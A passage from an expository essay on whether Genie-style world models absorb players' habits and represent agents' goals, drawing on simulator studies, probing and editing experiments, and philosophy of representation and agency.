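But even if the code stays tied to the jump, the dynamics model has few training examples of what happens without one. At 99% of gaps it receives code 5 and has to generate a jump, and only the other 1% show what happens otherwise. When a user chooses not to jump, the fox may fall, as it did in the few recorded mistakes. Or the model may give more weight to the gap than to the user's code and make the fox jump anyway. In training, ignoring the code in this way would have raised the loss at only one gap in a hundred.

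### Inferred and imposed actions

More footage would give the dynamics model more examples of rare choices, but some of the players' reasons for their choices would still not be on the screen. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model is then trained on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these recordings, opening either box always leads to a prize.

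If the model sees the expert open box 1, it is right to predict a prize. If a stranger picks box 1 at random, the chance of a prize is one half, but the model will still predict a prize with certainty. Let θ be the location of the prize, and let do(a) mean that someone imposed action a without knowing θ:

- inferred from the expert: p(prize | a) = Σ p(prize | θ, a) × p(θ | a) = 1
- imposed by the stranger: p(prize | do(a)) = Σ p(prize | θ, a) × p(θ) = ½

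Both sums run over the two possible locations and differ only in the last term, because only the expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues focused mainly on models that generate their own actions and then treat them as evidence about the world. A person who plays Genie is also in the stranger's position, since the choices in the training videos were made by players who often knew more than the frames show.

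In a platform game, a player who has practised a level may step off a ledge because they know there is a platform just below the edge of the screen. If most players who step off ledges know this, the step is usually followed by a safe landing in the videos. A user who steps off a ledge they have just drawn knows nothing about what lies below, but the simulator may still generate a platform there because that is what usually followed. Unlike in an ordinary game, nothing exists below the screen until Genie's dynamics model generates it, so the user's step could create the platform.

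The two probabilities are equal when the past frames contain everything that influenced the player's choice, and Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations sometimes do. But Genie's history covers only 1.6 seconds, so it leaves out the weeks a speedrunner may have spent practising a level.

Latent actions widen the gap between inferred and imposed actions. A player who holds "right" against a wall will probably get the code for doing nothing, so the code for "right" should occur in training almost only where the figure moved right. A user who picks that code beside a wall creates a combination that the encoder would hardly ever produce, and the dynamics model has had little chance to learn that the command can fail. Recorded key presses, by contrast, would include many failed commands. One could test Genie for this weakness by starting with the figure beside a wall, picking "right"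 repeatedly and checking whether the wall still blocks it.

### Models that follow the habit instead of the command

Google DeepMind has not released the 2024 Genie's weights, so it is difficult for outsiders to run such tests. But researchers have tested other simulators, most of them trained with recorded actions, and found that several followed the behaviour in their training data when the command differed from it.

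The closest comparison from video games is in *GameFactory* (2025), which describes a Minecraft simulator with about a billion parameters. Its developers trained one version on human play from the VPT dataset, in which the forward key made up 50.11% of key inputs and the backward key made up 0.32%. They trained another version on their own data, in which each of the four movement keys made up 13.56%. When the command was to jump on the spot, the version trained on human play showed the player jumping and moving forward. When the command was to move backward, it showed the player standing still. The version trained on balanced data showed the correct movement for both commands.

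The developers also compared how the pixels moved in generated and reference videos. The mean squared error was 107.67 after training on human play and 43.48 after training on balanced data. The test clips seem to come from the developers' own collection, which would favour the balanced version, so these figures may exaggerate the benefit of balancing. The jump is better evidence of habit because the error matches how people play. People in Minecraft usually jump while running forward, and the simulator added the run when the input was only a jump.

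Robot simulators make a similar error when their training data consist mostly of successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of a robot arm picking up a cup and putting it down, and altered the commands partway through, for example by making the gripper open too early. They ran the altered commands on the real arm to confirm that they failed. Then they gave a video model the original starting view and the failing commands, and checked whether its predicted ending was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure.

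After fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone, the model predicted outcomes closer to success for 27 of 30 failing sequences. When the fine-tuning data also included altered sequences with their true outcomes, the number fell to 10. *MiraBench* (2026) calls this tendency "optimism bias". In one of its examples, the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean lift.

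A simulator could also become less optimistic by predicting failure more often whatever the command. Xu and colleagues checked for this in a simulated environment. Their retraining raised the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly predicted would fail from 31% to 38%, but it also made the model much better at telling successes from failures, which it had previously done no better than chance. They then compared equal amounts of two kinds of failure data. With altered copies of successful sequences, the model scored successful actions 0.124 higher on average than failing ones, compared with 0.014 with ordinary failures from the robot's own attempts. The altered copies show what a different action would have led to from the same starting point, which recordings of habitual behaviour rarely do.

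Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in *AnyGoal*. When the training data nearly always pair a situation with the same action, a forward model can fit the data by ignoring the action and predicting what usually comes next. In the notation above, it learns p(next | past) instead of p(next | past, a). To look for signs of this, they kept the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed.

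In one of their tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a block into a set position. In the recordings, an agent far from the block usually heads towards it, and in those situations the model responded less to a swapped action. The other three tasks showed a similar pattern. Nam and colleagues caution that a weaker response does not necessarily mean the prediction is wrong, since the choice of action may actually matter less in some situations.

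Models trained on Push-T were also tested on planning for a new task, Avoid-T, in which the agent has to move around without touching the block. Models that worked from images did badly, while models given exact positions did adequately, so much of the difficulty in this task came from interpreting unfamiliar scenes. Other new tasks required precise contact with objects, and on these even the models given exact positions made prediction errors that were often ten to a thousand times larger than on the original tasks.

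In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how common such problems are in six robot video models trained on expert demonstrations. They ran 1,750 action sequences in a conventional simulator to get the correct results, then compared the models' predictions with them. The error measure combines the path of the robot's hand with a penalty for broken video. All six models had larger errors on sequences unlike the experts', by 0.022 to 0.048 metres. Training on a wider range of actions reduced every model's overall error, in one case by almost half. The measure does not show whether the wrong movements resembled the experts' habits, so the study is better evidence that varied data helps than that the models absorbed those habits.

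DreamDojo, a robot simulator that uses latent actions, is closer to Genie in design. In tests reported by *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), its generated video kept moving when the action was set to zero. DreamDojo's latent action model also gave a large response to two identical frames, so a code of zero may never have meant "do nothing". That could explain the movement, which otherwise looks like a habit.

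For Genie 2, there is only an anecdote, an outtake at the end of Parker-Holder and colleagues' announcement captioned "The character prefers parkour over snowboarding." A simulator trained on a lot of running and jumping might well turn a snowboarder into a runner. But the announcement does not report which keys the user pressed or how often this happened, so the clip illustrates what an absorbed habit could look like without being evidence of one.

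### Random play and skilled play

Random play is an obvious source of unusual actions. Bruce and colleagues used it to train a small version of Genie that other researchers could reproduce, using CoinRun games played by a program that pressed buttons at random. But such a program rarely gets far into a level.

Kazemi, Savov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration*, built their own reproduction of Genie and measured how much the kind of play in the training data matters. They collected 88,000 episodes of random play and 10,000 from a program they had trained to play well. Their main comparison used a variant that receives the true actions, so that mistakes in inferring codes would not affect the result. They tested it on new episodes by the skilled program. The variant's ΔPSNR, which measures how much the choice of action affects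 the generated frames, was 0.70 after training on random play and 1.89 after further training on skilled play. The match with the real frames also improved, from 31.66 to 34.44 decibels.

This does not show that skilled play is better training data than random play. The second model began as a copy of the first, so it had learned from both kinds of data. The test episodes also came from the same program as its additional training data. On test episodes of random play, its frames matched the real ones slightly less closely than the first model's did (32.09 decibels against 33.41), although two other measures of image quality improved.

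The results fit the recommendation by Zhang and colleagues if we separate variety in places from variety in actions. A forward model needs both. Random play includes many different actions but reaches few places, while skilled players reach many places and do much the same thing each time they are in one. A skilled player who occasionally pressed a random button would provide both kinds of variety, and ordinary players do so to some extent by making mistakes. Genie's speedruns and playthroughs probably cover many places, but better players make fewer mistakes for the model to learn from.

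*Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) reports that random samples of human play contained redundant footage of popular areas and missed some parts of the map entirely. The developers put together about a day of recordings chosen to cover the map, including paths that players seldom took, whereas their full model had used a year of gameplay. Selecting footage this way can fill in missing places, but it cannot supply actions that no player tried there.

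### Characters that nobody controls

The user's code is at least supposed to override the player's habits. For non-player characters, such as enemies and shopkeepers, there is nothing to override them. With no game program to move these characters, the dynamics model has to generate their behaviour along with everything else. If b stands for another character's move, the dynamics factor can itself be split in two:

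p(next | past, a) = Σ_b π_other(b | past) × p(next | past, a, b)

This assumes that the other character moves at the same time as the avatar and cannot react to the user's choice until the next frame. The term π_other is a policy, and even a perfect simulator that gave the user complete control of the avatar would have to reproduce that policy's effects.

Suppose an enemy charges 80% of the time when the fox comes within three steps, and otherwise stays still. To generate realistic games, the dynamics model has to make the enemy charge at about the right distance and with about the right frequency. It might do so by representing the enemy's goal, or it might only have learned which movements tend to follow which distances.

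Parker-Holder and colleagues show clips of non-player characters in Genie 2 and write that the model handles "even complex interactions with them". In one outtake, a ghost appears in a garden while the user is taking no action. Genie 2 therefore generated a character that the user's actions had not caused to appear, and then had to make it move.

In the platform games that Genie learned from, non-player characters mostly follow short programs, so any policy it learned for them would be a rule that a game designer wrote. In footage of multiplayer games, another person may control the second character. If the latent action codes track the first player's actions, the dynamics model has to predict the second player's actions from the frames alone. A simulator trained on such footage could learn a fuller model of the second player than of the first, whose place the user takes.

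When another character moves unpredictably, a latent action code may describe both that character's move and the avatar's. The dynamics model then has to predict only the behaviour that the code doesn't specify.

### Putting a policy back

The user's place can also go to a program. Bruce and colleagues trained a policy that chooses among Genie's codes and tested it in the real CoinRun game, not in the simulator. They proceeded in four steps:

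1. They took videos of a skilled program playing CoinRun, which Genie had almost certainly never encountered in training, and used Genie's latent action model to label each step with a code.
2. They trained a new network to predict the code from the latest frames, of which it received up to four. This network is the policy.
3. They took a small number of expert steps for which they knew the true action, and listed the actions that had occurred with each code.
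4. To play, the policy picked a code, and the real action came from that code's list.

For comparison, the researchers trained an "oracle" network to imitate the same expert from the true actions. With as few as 200 labelled expert samples for the third step, the policy using latent actions solved as many levels as the oracle. The scores are averages over five training runs, each tested on 100 levels. The latent actions were therefore as useful for imitation as the true ones, though this doesn't show that either network played as well as the expert.

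The lists ignore what is on the screen, so the method can work only if a code means roughly the same action everywhere. The result also suggests that the absorption of habits that Zhang and colleagues describe was limited in Genie's latent action model, at least for this game. A skilled CoinRun player jumps at nearly every gap. If Genie's encoder had left these jumps out of the codes because they were easy to predict, the new policy would have had no record of them to imitate and would have kept running into gaps. It did as well as the oracle, so the codes must have retained most of the expert's predictable moves.

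The test didn't involve the dynamics model, so it provides no evidence about that model's habits. The model could respond correctly to code 5 at every gap and still make the fox jump when the user picks another code.

One could connect the new policy to the dynamics model so that the two alternate, with the policy picking a code and the dynamics model generating the next frame. This would multiply the two factors and turn Genie into a video generator that also controls the player, as Sora does. An engineer could remove the new policy by disconnecting it, but any habits the dynamics model had learned would remain, because the parameters that store them also generate the rest of the picture.

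## What it takes to represent an agent

A dynamics model that makes the fox jump at gaps without being given a jump action reproduces one of the players' habits. Habits also leave traces in many things that represent nobody. People who cut across a lawn wear a path into it, and anyone can see from the path where most of them were going. Nothing in the lawn uses this information, and it makes no sense to call the path mistaken about the walkers. Before we credit Genie with representing a player, we need a standard that the lawn doesn't meet.

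### Three tests

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) asks what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. His answer depends on the system's "task function", a reliable behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The philosopher Egan summarises Shea's view as saying that a state is a representation if it has an exploitable relation, such as a correlation, to features of the environment that matter for the task, and if how the system processes it is crucial to performing the task. Genie learned to predict frames, so prediction is the natural candidate for its task function.

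Shea sets consciousness aside. People walking down a street process information about the movements of others without being conscious of it. So a representation of a player in Genie would not by itself be a sign of experience.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on this tradition to propose three criteria for neural networks, meant as building blocks for a theory and not as a strict definition. A state represents a property if:

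- it carries information about the property;
- the network uses that information to perform its task;
- the state can be wrong about the property.

For the first criterion, let Z be the property and h the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H is uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose that in half of a set of clips the player is heading for a coin, and in the other half for a door. Someone who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about the goal. If the activations allow a guess that is right 90% of the time for either goal, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that learns to guess the property from the activations. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the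 information is there.

A probe can extract information that the network does not use. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a probe to tell strong chess players from weak ones from the activations of a network that processes game records. The probe was right 69.3% of the time even when the network had random weights. An uneven mix of strong and weak players might explain some of this accuracy, but a random network has learned nothing about chess and cannot be relying on an estimate of skill.

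To find out whether a network uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the output. In what Harding calls ablation, the experimenter removes only the information about one property. If the network then does worse at its task, it was using that information. This is hard to do cleanly because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the activations, so a change that defeats one probe may leave the information readable in another way. Harding therefore requires the change to make every plausible successful probe less certain. The same activations also carry other information, so an edit meant to remove the player's goal might also blur the fox's position. The frames would then get worse even if the network wasn't using the goal.

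On Harding's account, a state is wrong when the rest of the network uses it as usual and so treats the input as having a property the input lacks. In a hypothetical example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the relevant state from "verb" to "noun" corrected the output, that would support the explanation.

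Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give to error. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, none of which concerns error. A state meets them if it carries information, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman also rejects the idea that representations have to explain success. Someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost.

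The essay *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues for a stricter condition, that a state represents something only if it can be wrong by the system's own standards. It also argues that a language model that predicts the next word well doesn't seem to be getting anything wrong.

Genie's training provides a standard of error, though a limited one. Suppose a state in the dynamics model encodes "heading for the coin" and makes the predicted fox curve towards the coin, while the recorded fox goes to the door. The predicted frame doesn't match the real one, and training penalises the mismatch. But suppose the player wanted the coin only to impress people watching the video. A state that encodes the coin and leaves out the audience predicts the frames just as well, so training doesn't penalise the omission. By this standard, Genie's states can only be about differences between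 players that affect the frames.

### Five things a simulator might represent

Researchers can disagree about what a state represents even when it passes all three tests. Shea mentions two such disputes in psychology. One is whether the brain's mirror neuron system represents other agents' goals or only patterns of action. The other is whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behavior.

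When a simulated fox jumps at a gap, the simulator may represent only that some pixels moved up. It may also represent more, for example that the fox is the figure under control, that the player tends to jump at gaps, that the player wants to reach the door, or that the player has seen the gap. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| What the model represents | Evidence that would show it | Tested in the 2024 Genie? |
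|---|---|---|
| That something changed | Replacing the code makes the predicted frame worse | Yes, with a positive result |
| Which object is under control | Editing a state transfers control to another figure | No, but example frames are suggestive |
| The policy behind the movements | A state gives the likely next action before the code arrives, and editing it changes the prediction | No |
| The goal the policy serves | A state stays the same when the route changes, and editing it redirects the behaviour | No |
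| What the agent sees or believes | Predictions depend on what the agent could see, even when that is out of date | No |

To measure ΔPSNR, Bruce and colleagues intervened on the codes by replacing the inferred ones with random ones. This made the frames worse, so the dynamics model uses the information in the codes. The codes can also be wrong. If the encoder encoded a fall as a jump, the decoder would draw the fox too high. The discarded encoder therefore represents changes in the picture, whether or not the player caused them.

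The evidence about the controlled object is weaker. Bruce and colleagues applied one code four times in a row to various starting pictures and report clear character movement, even in pictures that looked unlike the training games. Genie must therefore have some way to select what to move in an unfamiliar picture, but it could be moving whatever is near the middle.

A stronger test would use a scene with two foxes. The experimenter would record the activations when the left fox responds to the codes and when the right one does, add the difference between the two recordings to the activations in a new scene, and see whether control passes from one fox to the other.

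Genie's dynamics model may have learned some of the players' policy, but it could do so without estimating what the player will do. It might have learned only that characters near gaps are usually in the air. Existing probes of latent actions don't settle whether the model makes such an estimate, because those used by Nikulin, Xie and their colleagues recover the action that has just happened. The policy that Bruce's team trained for CoinRun does predict the next latent action, but it is a separate network from the dynamics model.

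It is harder to tell whether the later Genie models represent an agent. DeepMind's announcements show what these simulators can do, including animating characters that the user doesn't control, but they report no tests of the models' internal states.

### Inferring a movement and inferring a reason

To infer that the fox jumped, it is enough to compare two frames. To infer why, one also has to consider what else the player could have done. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by running a model of planning backwards. An agent that wants something usually takes an efficient route to it, so the route is evidence about what it wants. By Bayes' rule,

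P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from a model of planning. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal, so short routes are more likely, though the agent sometimes departs from them.

Suppose a fox jumps, and it is equally likely to be heading for a door straight ahead or a coin overhead. If a wall blocks the way to the door, the jump makes sense for either goal. With a 90% chance of a jump in both cases, the two goals remain equally likely. Now remove the wall. A fox heading for the door has little reason to jump, and might do so 10% of the time, while one that wants the coin still jumps 90% of the time. The probability that it wants the coin is now

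0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Genie's encoder could correctly output the same code in both scenes because the movement is the same. The probable reason for the movement differs, and it depends on a wall that didn't affect the movement.

Baker and colleagues tested their account on people watching animated agents move through simple mazes. Participants judged an agent's goal both while it was moving and in retrospect, and predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared these judgments with several models of inverse planning, some of which allowed for subgoals or changes of goal, and with a simple heuristic based on low-level motion cues. They concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way and are flexible about what kind of goal they attribute.

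In many platform games, the exit is on the right and players spend most of their time running towards it. A model that expects a figure to keep moving in the same direction will therefore look as if it represents where the player wants to be. This heuristic is a serious rival explanation for any sign that Genie has learned the player's goals.

Infants seem to attribute goals before they attribute beliefs. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, whose work Baker's team built on, found that babies between six and 12 months old expect even simple two-dimensional shapes to approach a goal efficiently. The infants could infer the environment, the action or the goal from the other two. Gergely's group called this way of understanding action the "teleological stance". It explains an action by the goal and the actual situation, without referring to the agent's beliefs. They argued that it forms the core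 of a later understanding that includes mental states.

The infants' flexibility suggests a way to test whether a model represents an agent's goal or only its habit. A researcher could show the model a fox that repeatedly jumps over a wall to get to a door, then remove the wall. A model that has learned only the habit should predict another jump, while one that represents the goal should predict that the fox will run straight to the door.

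The teleological stance fails when an agent is misinformed. If someone moves the coin while the fox is looking elsewhere, the fox will go to the old place, and nothing in the actual scene explains why. Predicting this requires some representation of what the fox has seen. The models Baker and colleagues tested don't include one, because they assume agents can see everything.

### Networks that model unseen people

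A network can learn something about the people who produced its data without being programmed to do inverse planning. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, because these help predict what the writer will say next.

Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's state halfway through an article. When he set the initial state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network therefore carried information about the author and used it.

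He also described an earlier experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Karvonen's chess experiment is closer to Genie because its data are records of people playing a game. He trained networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The records listed the moves but did not show the board or give the players' ratings. On the larger network, a probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights.

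He then edited the network's estimate of skill. In one method, he averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations as the network played. The table shows the larger network's win rate against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, over 5,000 games in each condition.

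| Starting position | Unedited | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop in the last column is weak evidence by itself, because almost any damage to a network might make it play worse, although Karvonen found that more than 98% of its moves were still legal. The improvement after random moves is harder to explain as damage. He suggests that after 20 poor moves the network represents the players as weak and so predicts more poor moves. If so, this is a clear case of misrepresentation, because the network's state indicates weak players when the moves were actually random. Correcting that state more than doubles the win rate.

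The network here represents a feature of the players' policy, namely how good their moves are. The experiment provides little evidence about whether it also represents their goals, because nearly all chess players want to win and a probe can only detect something that varies.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) had already studied goals and beliefs in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Their network, ToMnet, predicted how artificial agents would move around small grids containing walls and four objects. Each agent had its own preferences among the objects, which ToMnet did not receive as input. ToMnet compressed some of an agent's past behaviour into a summary and used it to predict what the agent would do on a new grid. When the researchers limited the summary to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object had similar summaries, even when ToMnet's only task was to predict the next step.

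ToMnet's predictions also took effort into account. In one version, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for moving, so they usually went to the nearest object. If an agent had gone a long way to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted with less confidence that the agent would seek the same one next time. Inverse planning supports the same inferences, but ToMnet learned them from examples.

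Another result comes close to the editing test. ToMnet's summaries of agents that had no memory and could see only nearby squares fell into two groups, which the researchers hadn't expected. When they set the summary to the centre of one group, ToMnet predicted that the agent would explore anticlockwise, and when they set it to the centre of the other, ToMnet predicted clockwise exploration. ToMnet was therefore using the summary to predict the agent's policy.

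To test whether ToMnet tracked agents' beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had agents see their preferred object, walk away to reach a subgoal, and then return. The objects sometimes swapped places in the meantime. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, while the agent saw only the five-by-five area around it. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would still head for the old location. If the agent could see the swap, ToMnet gave this a much lower probability. The pattern appeared even when the training data contained no swaps.

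With only one kind of agent, ToMnet could have got this right by learning that distant changes matter less. But the researchers also mixed agents with different fields of view, and ToMnet inferred from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see, then adjusted its predictions. This is better evidence that ToMnet represents what an agent sees. In a further experiment, ToMnet predicted the agents' beliefs explicitly, but the researchers had trained it on belief reports from the agents, so the result does not come from predicting behaviour alone.

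These experiments date from 2017 to 2024 and used small networks, none of which worked with video. ToMnet also had advantages that Genie lacks. It received the exact state of the grid and the agent's actions, and its input could include several episodes of the same agent, while Genie receives 1.6 seconds of pixels.

### Why Genie may not need the player's goal

The networks in these experiments had to predict what a person or agent would do next, while Genie's dynamics model receives a code for the action. If the player's goal affects the next frame only through the action, then

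p(next | past, a, goal) = p(next | past, a)

If the dynamics model's input already specifies that the fox jumps, adding that the player wants the coin doesn't improve the prediction. Representing the goal would not reduce the loss, so training would not favor it. The goal is even less useful to the encoder, which receives the next frame before it outputs a code.

The equation holds exactly only if the code captures everything that matters about the action. Genie's eight codes are coarse, so a single code might cover both a short hop and a long leap. A player who wants a coin overhead is likely to hop, and one who wants to cross a gap is likely to leap, so knowing the player's goal could help predict how far the fox travels. The effect may be small, since the coin and the gap are usually visible and the model could predict the distance from them directly.

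The equation doesn't apply to characters that nobody controls. Unless the code covers an enemy's movement, the dynamics model has to predict it from the past frames, much as ToMnet predicted its agents. Genie is therefore more likely to represent an enemy's goals than the player's. By the same reasoning, representing the player's goals would help a video generator such as Sora more than it would help Genie, because Sora has to generate the player's moves as well.

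### Whether Genie 3 is aware of the goal

Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, the web page for Genie 3, repeats DeepMind's remark about SIMA as "Genie 3 isn't aware of the goal". The plainest reading is that only SIMA received the instruction. Genie 3 may still have worked out the goal from SIMA's movements, just as Karvonen's network learned to estimate the players' ratings without receiving them.

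In their version of the remark, Parker-Holder and Fruchter add the comparison "Like any other environment". A conventional game tracks what the player wants only if a programmer has written code to do so. Genie 3 learned its behaviour from data, so it might track the player's goals even if nobody designed it to. If Genie 3 receives precise enough actions, the equation above gives a better reason than this comparison to think that DeepMind is right. But this is an expectation about what training would produce, and DeepMind reports no measurement that would confirm it.

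Someone might also argue that Genie can't represent an agent because it only generates images. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) divides world models into renderers, which output images, simulators, which output the physical state of a world, and planners, which output actions. It classes Genie 3 as a renderer, with "no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure". World Labs competes with Google DeepMind, and it considers simulators the most consequential category and places its own product Marble there. But it also classes one of its own models as a renderer, so the label isn't just a way to disparage a rival.

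The classification is based on what a system outputs, which is a poor guide to what it represents. Karvonen's network outputs only characters of text, but it represents the state of a chessboard. World Labs says that rendering, simulating and planning draw on largely the same knowledge, and points to robotics research that uses video renderers as a basis for predicting actions. These points weaken the argument that a renderer can't represent an agent, but they don't show that Genie 3 represents one. The shared knowledge World Labs describes is of geometry, physics and dynamics, and its planners receive a goal as input and don't have to infer another agent's goal.

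### An experiment with known goals

The measurements that Bruce and colleagues made, of image quality and control, can't show whether Genie represents a player's goal. A direct test needs players whose goals are known. Researchers could write programs to play a simple platform game, with half of them seeking a coin and half a door. The positions of the coin and the door should vary, so that a goal never amounts to a direction. Some of the programs should see only the area around the fox, while the video shows the whole level. The researchers would then train a small version of Genie on the videos, without actions or goals, and test it in four ways:

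1. Train a probe to read the program's goal from the dynamics model's activations. The test clips should reveal the goal early on, for instance when the fox runs past a coin, and then look alike in their last few frames. The probe should do better than one trained on a random network, and better than one that has only the fox's position and speed.
2. Change the activations from "coin" to "door" while keeping the frames and the code the same. If the model uses the goal, this should affect whatever the code leaves open, such as the length of a jump. It might also affect which way the fox drifts when the model fails to follow an unusual command.
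3. Add or remove a wall, so that the best route to the goal changes. The probe should still read the same goal, and the same edit should now favour the new route.
4. Move the coin when the program can't see it. If the model represents what the program has seen, its activations should still indicate the coin's old position as the place the program is heading for, and editing that position should change the prediction.

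A negative result in the first test could mean that the probe used the wrong categories. The first simple linear probes of a network trained on the board game Othello could not recover the board. Other researchers later succeeded by classifying each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Genie might likewise encode "the thing the fox is approaching" and have no general category for coins. If the probe succeeds but the edits make no difference, the model, like the lawn, contains information about the player that it doesn't use.

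The researchers should repeat the procedure on an enemy that also has a known goal. The dynamics model has to generate the enemy's moves, so the method is most likely to find a goal there, if it works at all. Finding the enemy's goal but not the player's would be good evidence that the codes make it unnecessary for Genie to model the player. DeepMind could run the same tests on the full-sized Genie without retraining it, using clips from programs with known goals.

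## Whether modelling an agent is a way of being one

If DeepMind ran these tests and found that Genie represents what a player wants, it would still be unclear whether Genie meets AE-1, the agency condition, because AE-1 requires an agent and a model of an agent might not be one. But the difference between modelling an agent and being one may be smaller than it looks. Anyone who could always predict a grandmaster's next move could play like a grandmaster by making the predicted moves. Karvonen's chess network plays this way. It learned only to continue game records, yet it won more than two-thirds of its games against Stockfish's lowest level.

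One can turn this thought into a general argument that a good enough model of a player is an agent:

1. To predict a player well, a simulator must compute what the player would do.
2. A system that computes what the player would do performs the function that makes the player an agent.
3. If functions are what matter, as computational functionalism holds, a system that performs this function meets the agency condition.

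To "compute what the player would do" can mean finding the player's likely action from the situation by any method, such as a long list of rules. It can also mean finding it as the player does, by working out where each action would lead and how much the player would like the result. A model that predicts well must do the first but need not do the second, and step 2 is plausible only if it does the second.

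### What a simulator has to work out

The user supplies the action, so Genie doesn't have to compute the player's choice in either sense, and the argument fails at its first step for the player and the fox. It applies better to characters whose actions nobody supplies, such as the players in Sora's videos and the enemies and shopkeepers in Genie's worlds.

Even in these cases, a simple rule may be enough for accurate prediction. If players jump at 99% of gaps, the rule "jump at gaps" predicts them about as well as a detailed model of their wish to survive. Such rules stop working when situations vary enough, because a network would need one rule for gaps, another for gaps with a coin above them, another for gaps with an enemy on the far side, and so on. At some point, a procedure that works out the best route takes up less of the network's capacity than all the rules. Varied footage therefore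 pushes a network towards the stronger kind of computation, but only experiments can show whether a given network has learned it.

### Storms, calculations and decisions

Even if a video generator worked out a player's next move by comparing where each option would lead, the philosopher John Searle's argument about simulation gives a reason to doubt that it would be anything like the player. He argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so we shouldn't expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

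Functionalists reply that some simulations really do what they simulate, even though a simulated storm isn't a storm. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 has to arrive at 42, and in doing so it adds the numbers. The blog post *dancing pixies* (2009) argues that the rain example begs the question. Rain has to consist of water, but the two sides disagree about whether a mind also needs a particular material. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, concludes from the storm only that a simulation doesn't automatically inherit every property of the thing it simulates. A functionalist still has to check whether a program has reproduced the functions that matter.

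In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers argues that having a mind is an organizational invariant, a property that depends only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. If he is right, any system with the same causal pattern as a mind also has a mind. Digestion is not an organizational invariant, because a system with the right pattern but no enzymes digests nothing. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, disagrees with Chalmers about minds. He thinks a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition without having that structure, just as a simulated furnace can't heat a real house.

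Computational functionalism agrees with Chalmers about consciousness, but agency is a separate question. Whether reasoning is part of an action depends on what the reasoning is connected to. Choosing seems to be like calculating, since a program that works out which move a simulated chess player would choose has found a move that an opponent at a real board would have to answer. A commentator can also go through the champion's reasons and work out that the champion will castle, but she hasn't castled, and she won't lose the game if castling is a mistake.

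People may use their own decision-making in this way all the time. On the simulation theory of mind, they predict what others will do by using their own minds as a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman and others developed it. To predict what a friend will do after missing the last train, you imagine missing it yourself and see what you would decide. Your decision-making system runs "off-line", as the encyclopedia puts it, so you predict that your friend will call a taxi instead of calling one yourself. According to Stich and Nichols's *Folk Psychology*, Gordon and Goldman rejected the view that people make such predictions mainly by applying an internal theory of how minds work.

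If the simulation theory is right, a system can run a whole decision process without acting on the decision. This counts against step 2, though not conclusively. The person in the chair is an agent anyway, so the example doesn't show that something that isn't an agent could have decision-making machinery. Unlike her, a simulator would have acquired the machinery only to make predictions, so it would have no ordinary use for the machinery that could be taken off-line.

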